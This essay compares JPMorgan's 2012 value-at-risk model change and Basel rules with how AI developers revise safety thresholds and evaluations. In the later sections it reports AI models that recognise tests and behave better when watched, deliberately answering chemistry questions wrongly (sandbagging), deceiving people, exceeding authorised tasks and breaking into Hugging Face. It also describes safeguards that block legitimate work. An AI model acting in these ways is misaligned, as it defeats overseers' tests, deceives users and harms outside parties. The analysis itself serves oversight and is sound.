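Levin's letter treats the $6.3 billion as an accurate prediction because the final loss was at least $6.2 billion, but the close match is partly luck. The measure estimates losses in a terrible year for credit markets, while the actual losses came in a fairly calm one, from a portfolio that had grown further since February. Still, unlike the new VaR, the measure showed risk rising sharply while the traders were adding to it.

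In March Hagan also proposed dividing the positions between two capital models to make the total capital requirement as low as possible. He argued that this was not an abuse, only a way to find the best result of "an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula". Several colleagues told him not to put such proposals in writing. The bank then let the office make an initial split on this basis, but did not let it move existing positions between the models afterward.

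### Reviewers without authority

JPMorgan's Model Review Group found mathematical and operational problems in the new VaR model and asked for plans to fix them, but it approved the model before anyone had made the fixes, and nobody ever finished them. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time the reviewers did not compare the two sets of results. The bank's inquiry found some evidence that pressure from the traders had hurried the review.

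The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, JPMorgan's main regulator, later concluded that the review group had little standing inside the bank. According to Levin's letter, the regulator found the bank using 40 VaR models that its own validation group had rejected. From January to April 2012, the portfolio breached the Chief Investment Office's risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, compared with six times in the last quarter of 2011. It exceeded one limit for 71 trading days in a row and was more than 1,000% over it by the end. When Drew heard about a breach of that limit in February, she wrote that she didn't remember the limit and that it was "old and outdated".

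The regulator could have known much of this in time, because JPMorgan had reported the four-day breach, the coming model and the large cut in VaR it would bring in routine e-mails. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that anyone at the regulator asked about any of them. One examiner said afterwards that the limit should have changed with the model, but at the time the regulator accepted the bank's plan to review all the office's limits before changing this one. In April, after newspapers had exposed the trades, an examiner asked about the limit that the portfolio had exceeded for 71 days. Weiland answered that the bank would replace it with "something more sensible and granular", and the regulator did not pursue the matter.

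One reason is that the regulator considered the office low-risk and paid more attention to other parts of the bank. Another is that the rules required a bank to get approval for a VaR model that set its capital requirement, but not for one that it used only for internal limits and public reports. JPMorgan therefore never submitted the new model, although the regulator later decided that it should have.

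### Eight revisions of one AI policy

Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times since September 2023. It publishes every version with a list of changes, whereas JPMorgan did not tell investors in April 2012 that it had changed its VaR model. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the full log. The last column of the table gives the direction of each change since March 2025, where it is clear from the log.

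| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard for the next level of safeguards | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral commitment to pause; added risk reports and public safety goals | Looser limits, more disclosure |
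| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defined the research threshold as a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity | Looser of two readings |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter oversight |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Excluded a constant or slowing pace of progress from the research threshold | Looser |

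The research threshold has moved most often. Version 2.1 split it into a lower level, the ability to automate entry-level AI research, and a higher one, the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the lower level, two weeks after Anthropic had called that level increasingly hard to rule out. The new requirement for regular risk reports kept most of the burden attached to the lower level.

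In April and July, Anthropic redefined what remained. The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress itself, which is harder to reach because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

Under the July revision, AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI research tools keep it at its usual level. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue.

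Both choices are defensible, and both made the threshold harder to cross. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, about a week after the second choice took effect. But the revised threshold was still meaningful, because Anthropic declared it met in November, when a company determined to avoid that finding could have revised the wording again.

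The log has much less detail on the chemical and biological threshold. Anthropic rewrote that threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", but the entry doesn't indicate whether the new version is easier or harder to meet. Readers have to work this out from the marked-up text on the company's website. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on the change.

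Version 2.2 has the most awkward timing, because it narrowed Anthropic's next level of security eight days before the company first put that level into effect. It removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model, from the threats the level had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a technique for bypassing its safeguards than from theft. The argument may well be right, but it would have applied equally several months earlier. On the other hand, companies often discover which parts of a standard are excessive only when they have to carry it out.

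### The promise to pause

According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The largest change in version 3.0 was to replace this commitment with the present split between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

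Whether a pause by one developer helps depends on how its competitors respond. Suppose Anthropic's models add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and a less careful rival's models add 0.3. If Anthropic paused and the rival's models stayed as dangerous as before, the total would fall from 0.4% to 0.3%. The pause would reduce the total unless it made the rival's models at least a third more dangerous. That could happen if Anthropic's customers and researchers moved to the rival, or if the rival stopped copying Anthropic's safeguards. But the rival might also slow down without Anthropic close behind. Anthropic's argument holds only if the added danger outweighs the effect of the slowdown, and nobody has measured either.

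A second defence is that Anthropic never gave up the right to change its mind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, notes that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

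Critics can accept all of this and still object that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic withdrew the promise when its leaders could see that such a time was coming. By then, employees, customers and legislators had formed a view of the company based partly on the promise. The escape clause also shows that Anthropic had considered competition from the start. If the commitment always depended on what rivals did, the company could have stated that condition as prominently as the commitment.

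The criticism grew when Anthropic reached its research threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Under the original approach, reaching a threshold this important would have required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before going further, but now it mainly triggers plans and reports.

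I would not equate this with JPMorgan's change of model.

The bank changed its measure during a breach without telling investors, whereas Anthropic changed its promise publicly, before the promise applied. But the two changes had a similar practical effect, because each let the firm avoid the most burdensome consequence of its own limit.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic kept a conditional form of the promise. It will delay when it is clearly in the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will also match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

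The word "all" matters here. Suppose three rivals have comparable models, and two of them have excellent safeguards. The third has poor ones. Anthropic is not in the lead and not all its rivals are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. The same happens if Anthropic simply can't tell how careful the third company is. The promises therefore apply least in a close race with a reckless competitor, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. (The policy does add that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.)

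OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, and to make the adjustment only if it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

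The case for such a clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use an equally capable model without them. The public announcement is a real protection, because outsiders could dispute OpenAI's account of its rival. But OpenAI would still have a commercial interest in how it judged a competitor's safety. If several developers adopted the same clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

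Banks face the same competitive pressure, but their capital rules contain no such clause. A bank must hold the minimum even if a rival has found a way to hold less. Governments agreed on common minimums in 1988 partly to stop banks in lenient countries from gaining an advantage. Anthropic's policy points towards a similar solution, describing third-party oversight of all frontier developers as the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

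### Limits that cost something

Some AI limits have changed what developers did. The clearest example is ASL-3, a set of safeguards Anthropic activated in May 2025 as a precaution against biological misuse. They include filters that block dangerous answers, controls on which users are exempt from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and stronger security against theft. In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to keep these protections at least as strong, so the rewrite that removed the pause did not remove them.

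In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision must have cost OpenAI some revenue, but it was based on standards for the model's behaviour, not on a capability threshold, and a model that ignores instructions is also a worse product.

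Anthropic then slowed down, though no rule required it to. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up with development.

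This weakens the suspicion that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because it would never accept the cost of a pause. The training delay doesn't replace the commitment, because a company that chooses when to pause can also choose when to stop pausing. The benefit may also be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research would continue during it.

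### What OpenAI did after the Critical rating

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might reach the Critical level and two days after confirming that it had. The rating could therefore have delayed the release by at most 27 days.

OpenAI did restrict the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) among the new measures. At launch, people could use Astra to review code for security flaws but not to write programs that exploit them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to give trusted users wider access later.

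The restrictions also made the product worse for some customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, and could slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. For software developers using the model's API, such a task would end, while ChatGPT users might get a chance to review it.

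OpenAI had also stopped training new models for two weeks that summer, but for a different reason. Fortune (2026) reports that the pause came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and that OpenAI did not discover the break-in for a week. Astra was not involved. OpenAI thus halted training after an actual incident, but responded to the Critical rating with safeguards and a controlled release.

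None of this violated the framework, which allows OpenAI to proceed once it considers its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI respected the threshold in the sense that it declared the threshold crossed and made some sacrifices. But the threshold did not keep a model with Critical abilities off the market for long, and the policy did not require that, even though Critical is its highest level.

### Telling an honest revision from an evasive one

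A company that wants a looser limit can usually find a respectable reason for one, so the timing of the change matters as well as the reason. JPMorgan began work on its model months before the breach, which counts in the bank's favour, but it hurried the model's approval after the breach. A revision to an AI policy can be judged the same way, by whether it came when the company had learned something or when a model was about to be affected. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy does badly on this test. Version 3.0 does somewhat better, since it came before any model had triggered a pause. A developer could remove most of the doubt about its motives by applying a new definition only to models it has not yet begun to test.

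Loosening a threshold is only weak evidence that someone wanted to avoid it. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a threshold, two in a row would both loosen it a quarter of the time, so Anthropic's changes to its research threshold in April and July prove little. Some other parts of its policy became stricter, for example when the Trust gained power over outside reviews. JPMorgan's plan of December 2011 is stronger evidence, because it listed how many billions each model change would save before the bank had approved the new models. People trying to improve a measurement don't normally know in advance how much lower the result will be.

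It also matters whether the person who approves a revision benefits from it. At JPMorgan, Hagan worked for the people whose risk he measured, and the reviewers who were supposed to check his work could not delay a model that the business wanted. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. That is a stronger check, but no outsider has to agree. Levin's letter proposed a stricter rule for banks, under which regulators would bar an unconventional modelling technique until the bank showed it was at least as accurate and reliable as the old one.

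The best test is to run the old and new measures side by side. JPMorgan could have done this for three months, or 63 trading days, while still holding the traders to the old limit. If the new VaR was right, losses should have exceeded it on about three days. If the true VaR was twice as high, losses should have exceeded the new figure on about 13 days, assuming they followed a bell curve. The bank would have had fairly clear evidence of whether the new measure was right before it let the traders take more risk.

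A parallel run also shows how to adjust the limit. The new model halved the office's measured value-at-risk, so a proportional cut would have lowered the limit from $95 million to $47.5 million, and the office would still have been in breach. The bank considered a limit of $70 million, which was much looser than a proportional one. Keeping the limit at $95 million made sense only if the new model was more accurate and the bank had always meant to accept that much risk, but the bank had not established either.

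AI developers can't count exceptions, but when they revise a threshold, they can assess a model under both the old and the new wording and publish both results. This should take little extra work, because most of the evidence is the same. Readers could then see whether the revision changed the decision about that model.

Developers already do something similar with their tests. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety document by OpenAI (2026), records that the company updated some alignment tests after the launch and added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards and compared it with what outsiders had found in its reward programmes between April and September 2026 before declaring the related safety goal complete. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) still shows the goal's original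 wording and target date, so anyone can check whether the company met that goal or an easier one.

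## Does relying on a measure change the risk it measures?

Comparing two measures works only if the risk stays the same whichever one people use, and in banking it may not. If many banks sell when their VaR rises, their sales push prices down and make the market more volatile, which raises VaR again. An AI model can also change in response to the tests developers use to judge it, and some models recognise when they are being tested.

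### Risk from inside the market

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, distinguish between shocks that come from outside a market and shocks that its own participants create or amplify, which they call endogenous risk. They illustrate it with the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames that began to sway violently within moments of opening in June 2000 and had to close for more than 18 months. Its engineers had apparently assumed that thousands of people walking at random would never step in time, so their small sideways pushes would cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly as the number of people on the bridge rose to 156, then grew sharply when ten more were added.

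VaR models usually make a similar assumption by treating price changes like roulette results, which don't depend on anyone's bets. Danielsson and Shin think a market in a crisis is more like poker. If traders hold different positions, their reactions to falling prices largely cancel out, and the roulette assumption does little harm. It fails when many traders hold the same positions and follow the same rule.

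The stock market crash of 1987 is their earliest case. Funds worth around $100 billion, or 3% of the American market, followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell shares as prices fell. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. Under the strategy, the funds should have sold $12 billion of shares, but they managed to sell only $4 billion, so they still had a lot to sell when the market opened on Monday, the day of the crash.

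How much portfolio insurance contributed to the 1987 stock market crash is disputed. Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* cites a comparison in which the five national markets that used it fell less, on average, than the eighteen that did not. Portfolio insurance therefore can't explain the worldwide crash by itself, though it may have deepened the fall in New York.

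### The selling loop in numbers

Suppose ten banks each own $100 million of the same shares, with a daily standard deviation of 1%. Each bank's one-day 99% VaR is $2.33 million, and each has set its VaR limit at exactly that amount. The banks update their estimate of volatility every evening with the RiskMetrics weighting,

new σ² = 0.94 × old σ² + 0.06 × r²,

where σ is the daily standard deviation and r is the day's price change, both in percent. Assume also that every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 2.5%. Then bad news arrives, and the shares fall by 3%.

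| Day | Cause of the fall | Fall in price | New estimate of σ | Each bank's VaR that evening | Each bank's sales the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News | 3.0% | 1.22% | $2.75 million | $14.8 million |
| 2 | Banks' sales | 3.7% | 1.49% | $2.74 million | $11.9 million |
| 3 | Banks' sales | 3.0% | 1.62% | $2.46 million | $3.4 million |
| 4 | Banks' sales | 0.8% | 1.58% | $2.26 million | None |

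On the second day, each bank sells enough to meet its limit at the previous evening's volatility, but the sales of all ten raise volatility and put every bank over its limit again. By the fourth evening, the banks are back within their limits and the price has fallen by about 10%, with only 3 points of that due to the news.

If only one bank had such a limit, it would also sell $14.8 million of shares after the news. The price would fall by another 0.4%, but the bank would be within its limit that evening and would stop selling, so the rule would not do the damage it does when ten banks follow it.

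How quickly the model reacts to new price changes matters just as much. The slowest exponential weighting that Jorion considers gives the latest day's price change a weight of 0.8% instead of 6%. The 3% fall would then raise the estimate of σ only to 1.03%. Each bank would have to sell less than $60,000 of shares, and the loop would never start. A model that reacts quickly usually forecasts the next day's losses better, but it also makes banks sell at the same time.

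In May 2001, Daníelsson, Embrechts and five other academics warned the Basel Committee in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that VaR rules could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. Without the rules, some bolder institutions would buy when cautious ones sold, which would limit the fall in price. Under the rules, falling prices push the bolder institutions up against their own limits, so they can't buy. In the simulations the paper cites, VaR regulation made price falls deeper and longer, and sometimes a market stopped working altogether. The simulations show that this mechanism is possible, but they use no market data and can't show how often it operates.

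### Goodhart's law

One of the seven academics was Charles Goodhart, the British economist behind Goodhart's law, a more general version of the problem. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his original wording, which says that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law* quotes Daníelsson's version for finance: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

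Using a statistical pattern to control something can weaken the pattern. For VaR, the pattern is the link between past and future price changes. A model fitted to data from years when banks traded independently includes no data on a market in which they all sell at once. Daníelsson and colleagues conclude that data from just before a crisis become useless for estimating risk once the crisis starts.

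That is too strong as a general rule. Bank of America's frequently updated model held up well in 2008, so a good model can apparently keep up with a market that its own users are disturbing. But a bank that keeps up by selling quickly adds to the disturbance, and its backtest doesn't record the losses its sales cause at other banks.

### How much selling did VaR cause?

Critics first blamed VaR for a real crisis in 1998. The VaR-based capital rules had come into force that January. Russia defaulted on its debt in August, markets became turbulent, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed.

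Jorion calls the timing a coincidence. He calculated what the capital requirement would have been for a fixed holding of American shares and found that it peaked only at the end of November, when the crisis was over, because the sixty-day average delayed its rise. Under the slow weighting, yesterday's VaR would have overridden that average only after a one-day price change of about 33 standard deviations. Banks also had far more capital than the rules required. Jorion's later study, *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2007), puts the market risk charge at about 2% of large American banks' total capital requirement, so even a 50% increase in the charge would have raised the total by only 1%.

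Banks would also have needed similar positions to start the loop. Jorion reports that the daily trading results of six large American banks were only weakly correlated between January 1998 and March 2000. He puts the average correlation at 0.12 in the earlier study and 0.17 in the later one, and says it doubles over five-day periods. But an average over more than two years could be low even if the banks lost money together for a few weeks, and fee income would lower the correlation.

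These arguments largely rule out the regulators' capital charge as a cause, but not the limits that banks set for their own traders. The rules never required banks to manage their trading with the same slow VaR that they reported to supervisors, though Jorion assumes they did. JPMorgan later used a different VaR for its internal limits. A trading desk with a fast model and a tight limit could have behaved like the banks in the table. There is no public data on how much such desks sold in 1998.

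Borrowing is a simpler explanation. Hedge funds and banks' trading desks had borrowed heavily to make the same trades. When prices moved against them, lenders demanded more collateral, and those who could not provide it had to sell. Danielsson and Shin describe the 1998 loop this way, without involving a VaR limit. *A Review of Financial Market Events in Autumn 1998*, an official BIS review for central banks, blames excessive borrowing and inadequate allowance for the effect of sales on prices. It also notes that many firms had copied one another's trading and risk management strategies, so a common measure may have contributed.

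The evidence from 2008 is more favourable to the critics. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, studied eight large American banks and securities firms. They started from a simple rule under which a bank keeps its equity E equal to its VaR. If v is the VaR per dollar of assets and A is the bank's total assets, then

E = v × A, so A / E = 1 / v.

A bank that must hold equity at least equal to its VaR can own $25 billion of assets if it has $1 billion of equity and its VaR is 4 cents per dollar of assets. If VaR rises to 5 cents, the bank can own only $20 billion and must sell $5 billion, just when other banks are selling too. In calm years VaR falls, and banks borrow to buy more.

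The eight firms roughly followed this pattern. During the crisis, their VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five times its pre-2007 standard deviation. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, their ratio of assets to equity fell by more than five times its own pre-2007 standard deviation. Their ratio of VaR to equity barely changed.

A closer look at five investment banks gives a weaker result. Under the rule, doubling VaR per dollar should halve the ratio of assets to equity, but Adrian and Shin's estimates imply a fall of only 23% to 28%. The firms' reported VaR also peaked in June 2009, months after the sharpest cuts, so they must have been responding to something that changed sooner than the figures they published.

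That may have been pressure from lenders, who impose the limit in Adrian and Shin's own theoretical model. A lender that accepts $100 of securities as collateral for a $98 loan lets the bank buy $50 of assets for each dollar of equity. If the lender cuts the loan to $96, the bank can buy only $25 of assets per dollar. It then has to sell half its assets or find more equity, whatever its VaR is.

Losses can also force sales, even when VaR per dollar of assets stays the same. Suppose the bank with $1 billion of equity and $25 billion of assets loses 1% of its assets. Its equity falls to $750 million, and it must sell $6 billion of assets to get back to $25 of assets per dollar of equity. That is more than the $5 billion it had to sell when VaR rose by a quarter.

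None of these studies estimates how much of the selling in 2008 was due to VaR limits, how much to lenders' demands and how much to losses. The three are hard to separate because lenders also demand more collateral when measured risk rises. The evidence supports the view that measured risk and heavy borrowing drove a self-reinforcing cycle of selling, but it gives little reason to think that the VaR-based capital charge was the main cause.

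### Training to the test

Goodhart's law applies more directly to AI developers than to banks. Developers have no portfolio to sell, but they can train a model on anything they can measure. A capability score is only a proxy for danger, and Touzet and colleagues note that a benchmark score often reflects several abilities at once. The proxy is useful as long as the score and the danger rise and fall together, but training can change one without the other.

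Training a model on questions like those in a test can raise its score more than its ability. Near a capability threshold, this would cause a false alarm, which costs the developer money but harms nobody. The opposite error is more dangerous. If safety training teaches a model to refuse or fail the kinds of questions testers ask, the model's score may fall while most of the dangerous ability remains.

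A developer can also get a misleading score without training on the test. Suppose it makes 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score on a test of dangerous ability. All 20 have a true ability of 55 points, the threshold is 50, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of 20 such scores is on average about 9 points too low, so the chosen version would score about 46 and appear safe, even though it is no less capable than the others. On a second test with new questions, that version would score 55 on average, which would reveal the mistake.

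### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use creates a problem that new questions may not solve. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share t of ordinary tasks, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

t × (1 − r).

If a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If its successor misbehaves in 20% of ordinary tasks but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 1% even though the actual rate has doubled.

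Models can already recognise many tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester.

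A model may recognise a test, and even mention it, and still behave as it would have anyway. But when Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so part of its good behaviour had apparently depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a similar effect in 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model reasoned more often about being tested, and further experiments indicated that this reasoning reduced the misbehaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

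Their work also included an artificial scenario that resembles a capability threshold. In it, o3 came across documents suggesting that developers would not release a model that did too well at chemistry, and it deliberately answered some questions wrongly. The threshold caused the low score in this case, though one scenario can't show how often this would happen in a real assessment.

By February 2026 the problem had stopped Apollo Research from formally assessing Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in early tests, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo expected to learn little without long additional experiments.

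This problem is worse for AI than for banking. A bank's selling disturbs the market only if the bank is very large or many others sell too, as the example of the single bank with a VaR limit shows. But a single model that recognises tests is enough to make a developer's measurement unreliable. Repeated training can then make the measurement even less reliable, because a model that behaves well only in tests earns the same reward as one that always behaves well. When selling by banks leads to more selling, everyone can see the losses within days, whereas a model that passes its tests for the wrong reason produces no signal until it does harm.

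### One test for every developer

Developers that use the same test are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing the danger. The chance that all three developers miss it is 10% if they use the same test, but only 0.1% if they use independent tests. With independent tests, a single test that detected the danger would also prompt the other two developers to look again.

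Developers can make the same mistakes even when their tests differ, for example if they use AI models to grade the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark dataset, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second AI grader would therefore often repeat the first one's mistake.

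An advantage of common tests is that outsiders can compare the results. Bank supervisors also wanted comparable results in 1996, but they let banks choose their own models, so the errors did not have to be identical. Daníelsson and colleagues support banks reporting to the regulator, but warn that if the regulator then publishes the banks' combined positions, this too may lead banks to act alike.

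A single official AI test would be especially risky now because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. If experts came to reject the test two years later, it could mislead every developer until then.

### When a rival nears a threshold

A developer that reports it is close to a threshold also tells its competitors that it may soon have a more powerful product. Suppose two developers each plan twelve weeks of safety testing. One announces that its model is near a threshold, and the other shortens its own testing to ten weeks to avoid falling behind. The first then cuts its testing to eight weeks, and the second to six. Both models will be released with less testing than planned, although neither model has changed. As in the selling loop, each firm's reaction worsens the situation the other is reacting to.

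This is only a possibility, because no one has measured well how such announcements affect rivals. Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor does would strengthen the loop. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually exposed to this loop because it depends on the pace of AI progress. If a company announces that it has crossed the threshold and others respond by investing more in automated research, the pace may rise further. Rivals could also slow down, since a developer that publicly does so gives them some room to do the same.

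### No forced selling

AI developers have one advantage over banks. A bank over its limit has to sell shares it holds to someone else, at a price that affects every other owner. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, British regulators suspended a solvency test for several weeks so that it would not force life insurers to sell into a falling market. Financial regulators may therefore have to loosen a limit just when risk is highest.

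A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold can withhold it. The developer may lose customers to a rival, but withholding the model does not make the rival's model more dangerous or push that model over a threshold. Developers and regulators therefore have no equivalent reason to suspend a threshold in an emergency.

Developers can also replace a test that has become unreliable. A bank can't obtain a second history of market prices, but testers can write new questions and keep them secret until the assessment. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on a popular mathematics test with their scores on new problems of the same difficulty, written for the study. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, showing that their scores on the popular test had been inflated,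 while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

New test questions are less useful if the model recognises tests by their general style. Testers then need cases that closely resemble ordinary use, and they can check the resemblance by measuring how often the model can tell test cases from ordinary ones.

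## What replaced value-at-risk in the rules, and which repairs could serve AI?

Bank regulators began replacing value-at-risk (VaR) in 2009, and at the end of 2026 many large banks still use it to calculate their capital. AI testers can replace a test that stops working much faster. Most of the regulators' repairs limit the damage that a wrong model can do, and several may have counterparts for AI.

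### Data from a bad year

The Basel Committee made its first repair in July 2009, in a package known as Basel 2.5. Banks had estimated VaR from recent prices, so their capital requirements were low just before the crisis. Under Basel 2.5, a bank also calculates a stressed VaR, which applies the price changes of a twelve-month crisis period, such as 2008, to its current positions. The bank multiplies each figure by at least three and adds the results.

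Suppose the $100 million portfolio has a daily standard deviation of 0.5% in today's calm market and had one of 2% in the crisis year. Its ten-day VaR is $3.7 million and its stressed VaR is $14.7 million, so the requirement is

3 × ($3.7 million + $14.7 million) ≈ $55 million,

or five times the $11 million under the 1996 formula. If the market then becomes as turbulent as in the crisis year, the requirement rises to $88 million. That is an increase of $33 million, exactly as much as under the old formula. Stressed VaR made banks hold more capital in advance, but it did not reduce the extra capital they had to find when markets turned, so it did little about the pressure on them all to sell at once.

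Basel 2.5 also introduced the incremental risk charge, which covers defaults and downgrades in the trading book. It is based on a loss that should occur in only one year in a thousand. If a bond has a 0.7% chance of defaulting within a year, its VaR at that level is the full $100 instead of zero. But no backtest can check this figure, and in 1996 supervisors had refused to accept such figures for trading portfolios.

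### Checking each desk

The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which the Committee finished in 2016 and revised in 2019, replaces both VaR figures with one expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes in a stressed period. Under a bell curve the change makes almost no difference. The portfolio with a one-day 99% VaR of $2.33 million has a 97.5% expected shortfall of $2.34 million. But if a trader adds the contract that loses $50 million on one day in 200, VaR stays the same and expected shortfall becomes

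(0.5% × $50 million + 2% × $2.2 million) / 2.5% ≈ $11.8 million.

Supervisors cannot test an average by counting the days on which losses exceed it, so they still backtest VaR. As in 1996, the figure that sets a bank's capital differs from the one supervisors check against actual results.

Under the 1996 rules, regulators approved a model for the whole bank, so good results on one trading desk could hide a bad model on another. Under the Fundamental Review, each desk needs its own approval. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's guide to the proposed American version, explains that a desk with too many exceptions would lose the use of its model as soon as regulators finished their quarterly review. It would then have to use a standardised formula, which usually requires more capital.

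Each desk also has to pass a profit-and-loss attribution test. A bank values its positions with one set of models for its accounts and usually measures their risk with a simpler set. The test compares the daily profits and losses that the two sets produce. If the risk model omits something that moves prices, the results will differ, even in a year without exceptions. Banks that used AAA corporate bond yields to represent mortgage securities made the kind of mistake this test could catch, if their accounts valued the securities correctly.

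### A floor and a simple ratio

In 2017 the Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's total requirement. A bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardised formulas would give.

Suppose the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion. At the 8% minimum, the models alone would require $4.8 billion of capital. The floor raises this to

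8% × 72.5% × $100 billion = $5.8 billion.

If the bank then adopts a more lenient model that gives $50 billion, it still needs $5.8 billion of capital, so it gains nothing. But a bank whose models give $90 billion can still save $0.8 billion by finding one that gives $80 billion. The floor also applies to the bank as a whole, so cautious estimates for loans can offset low ones in the trading book.

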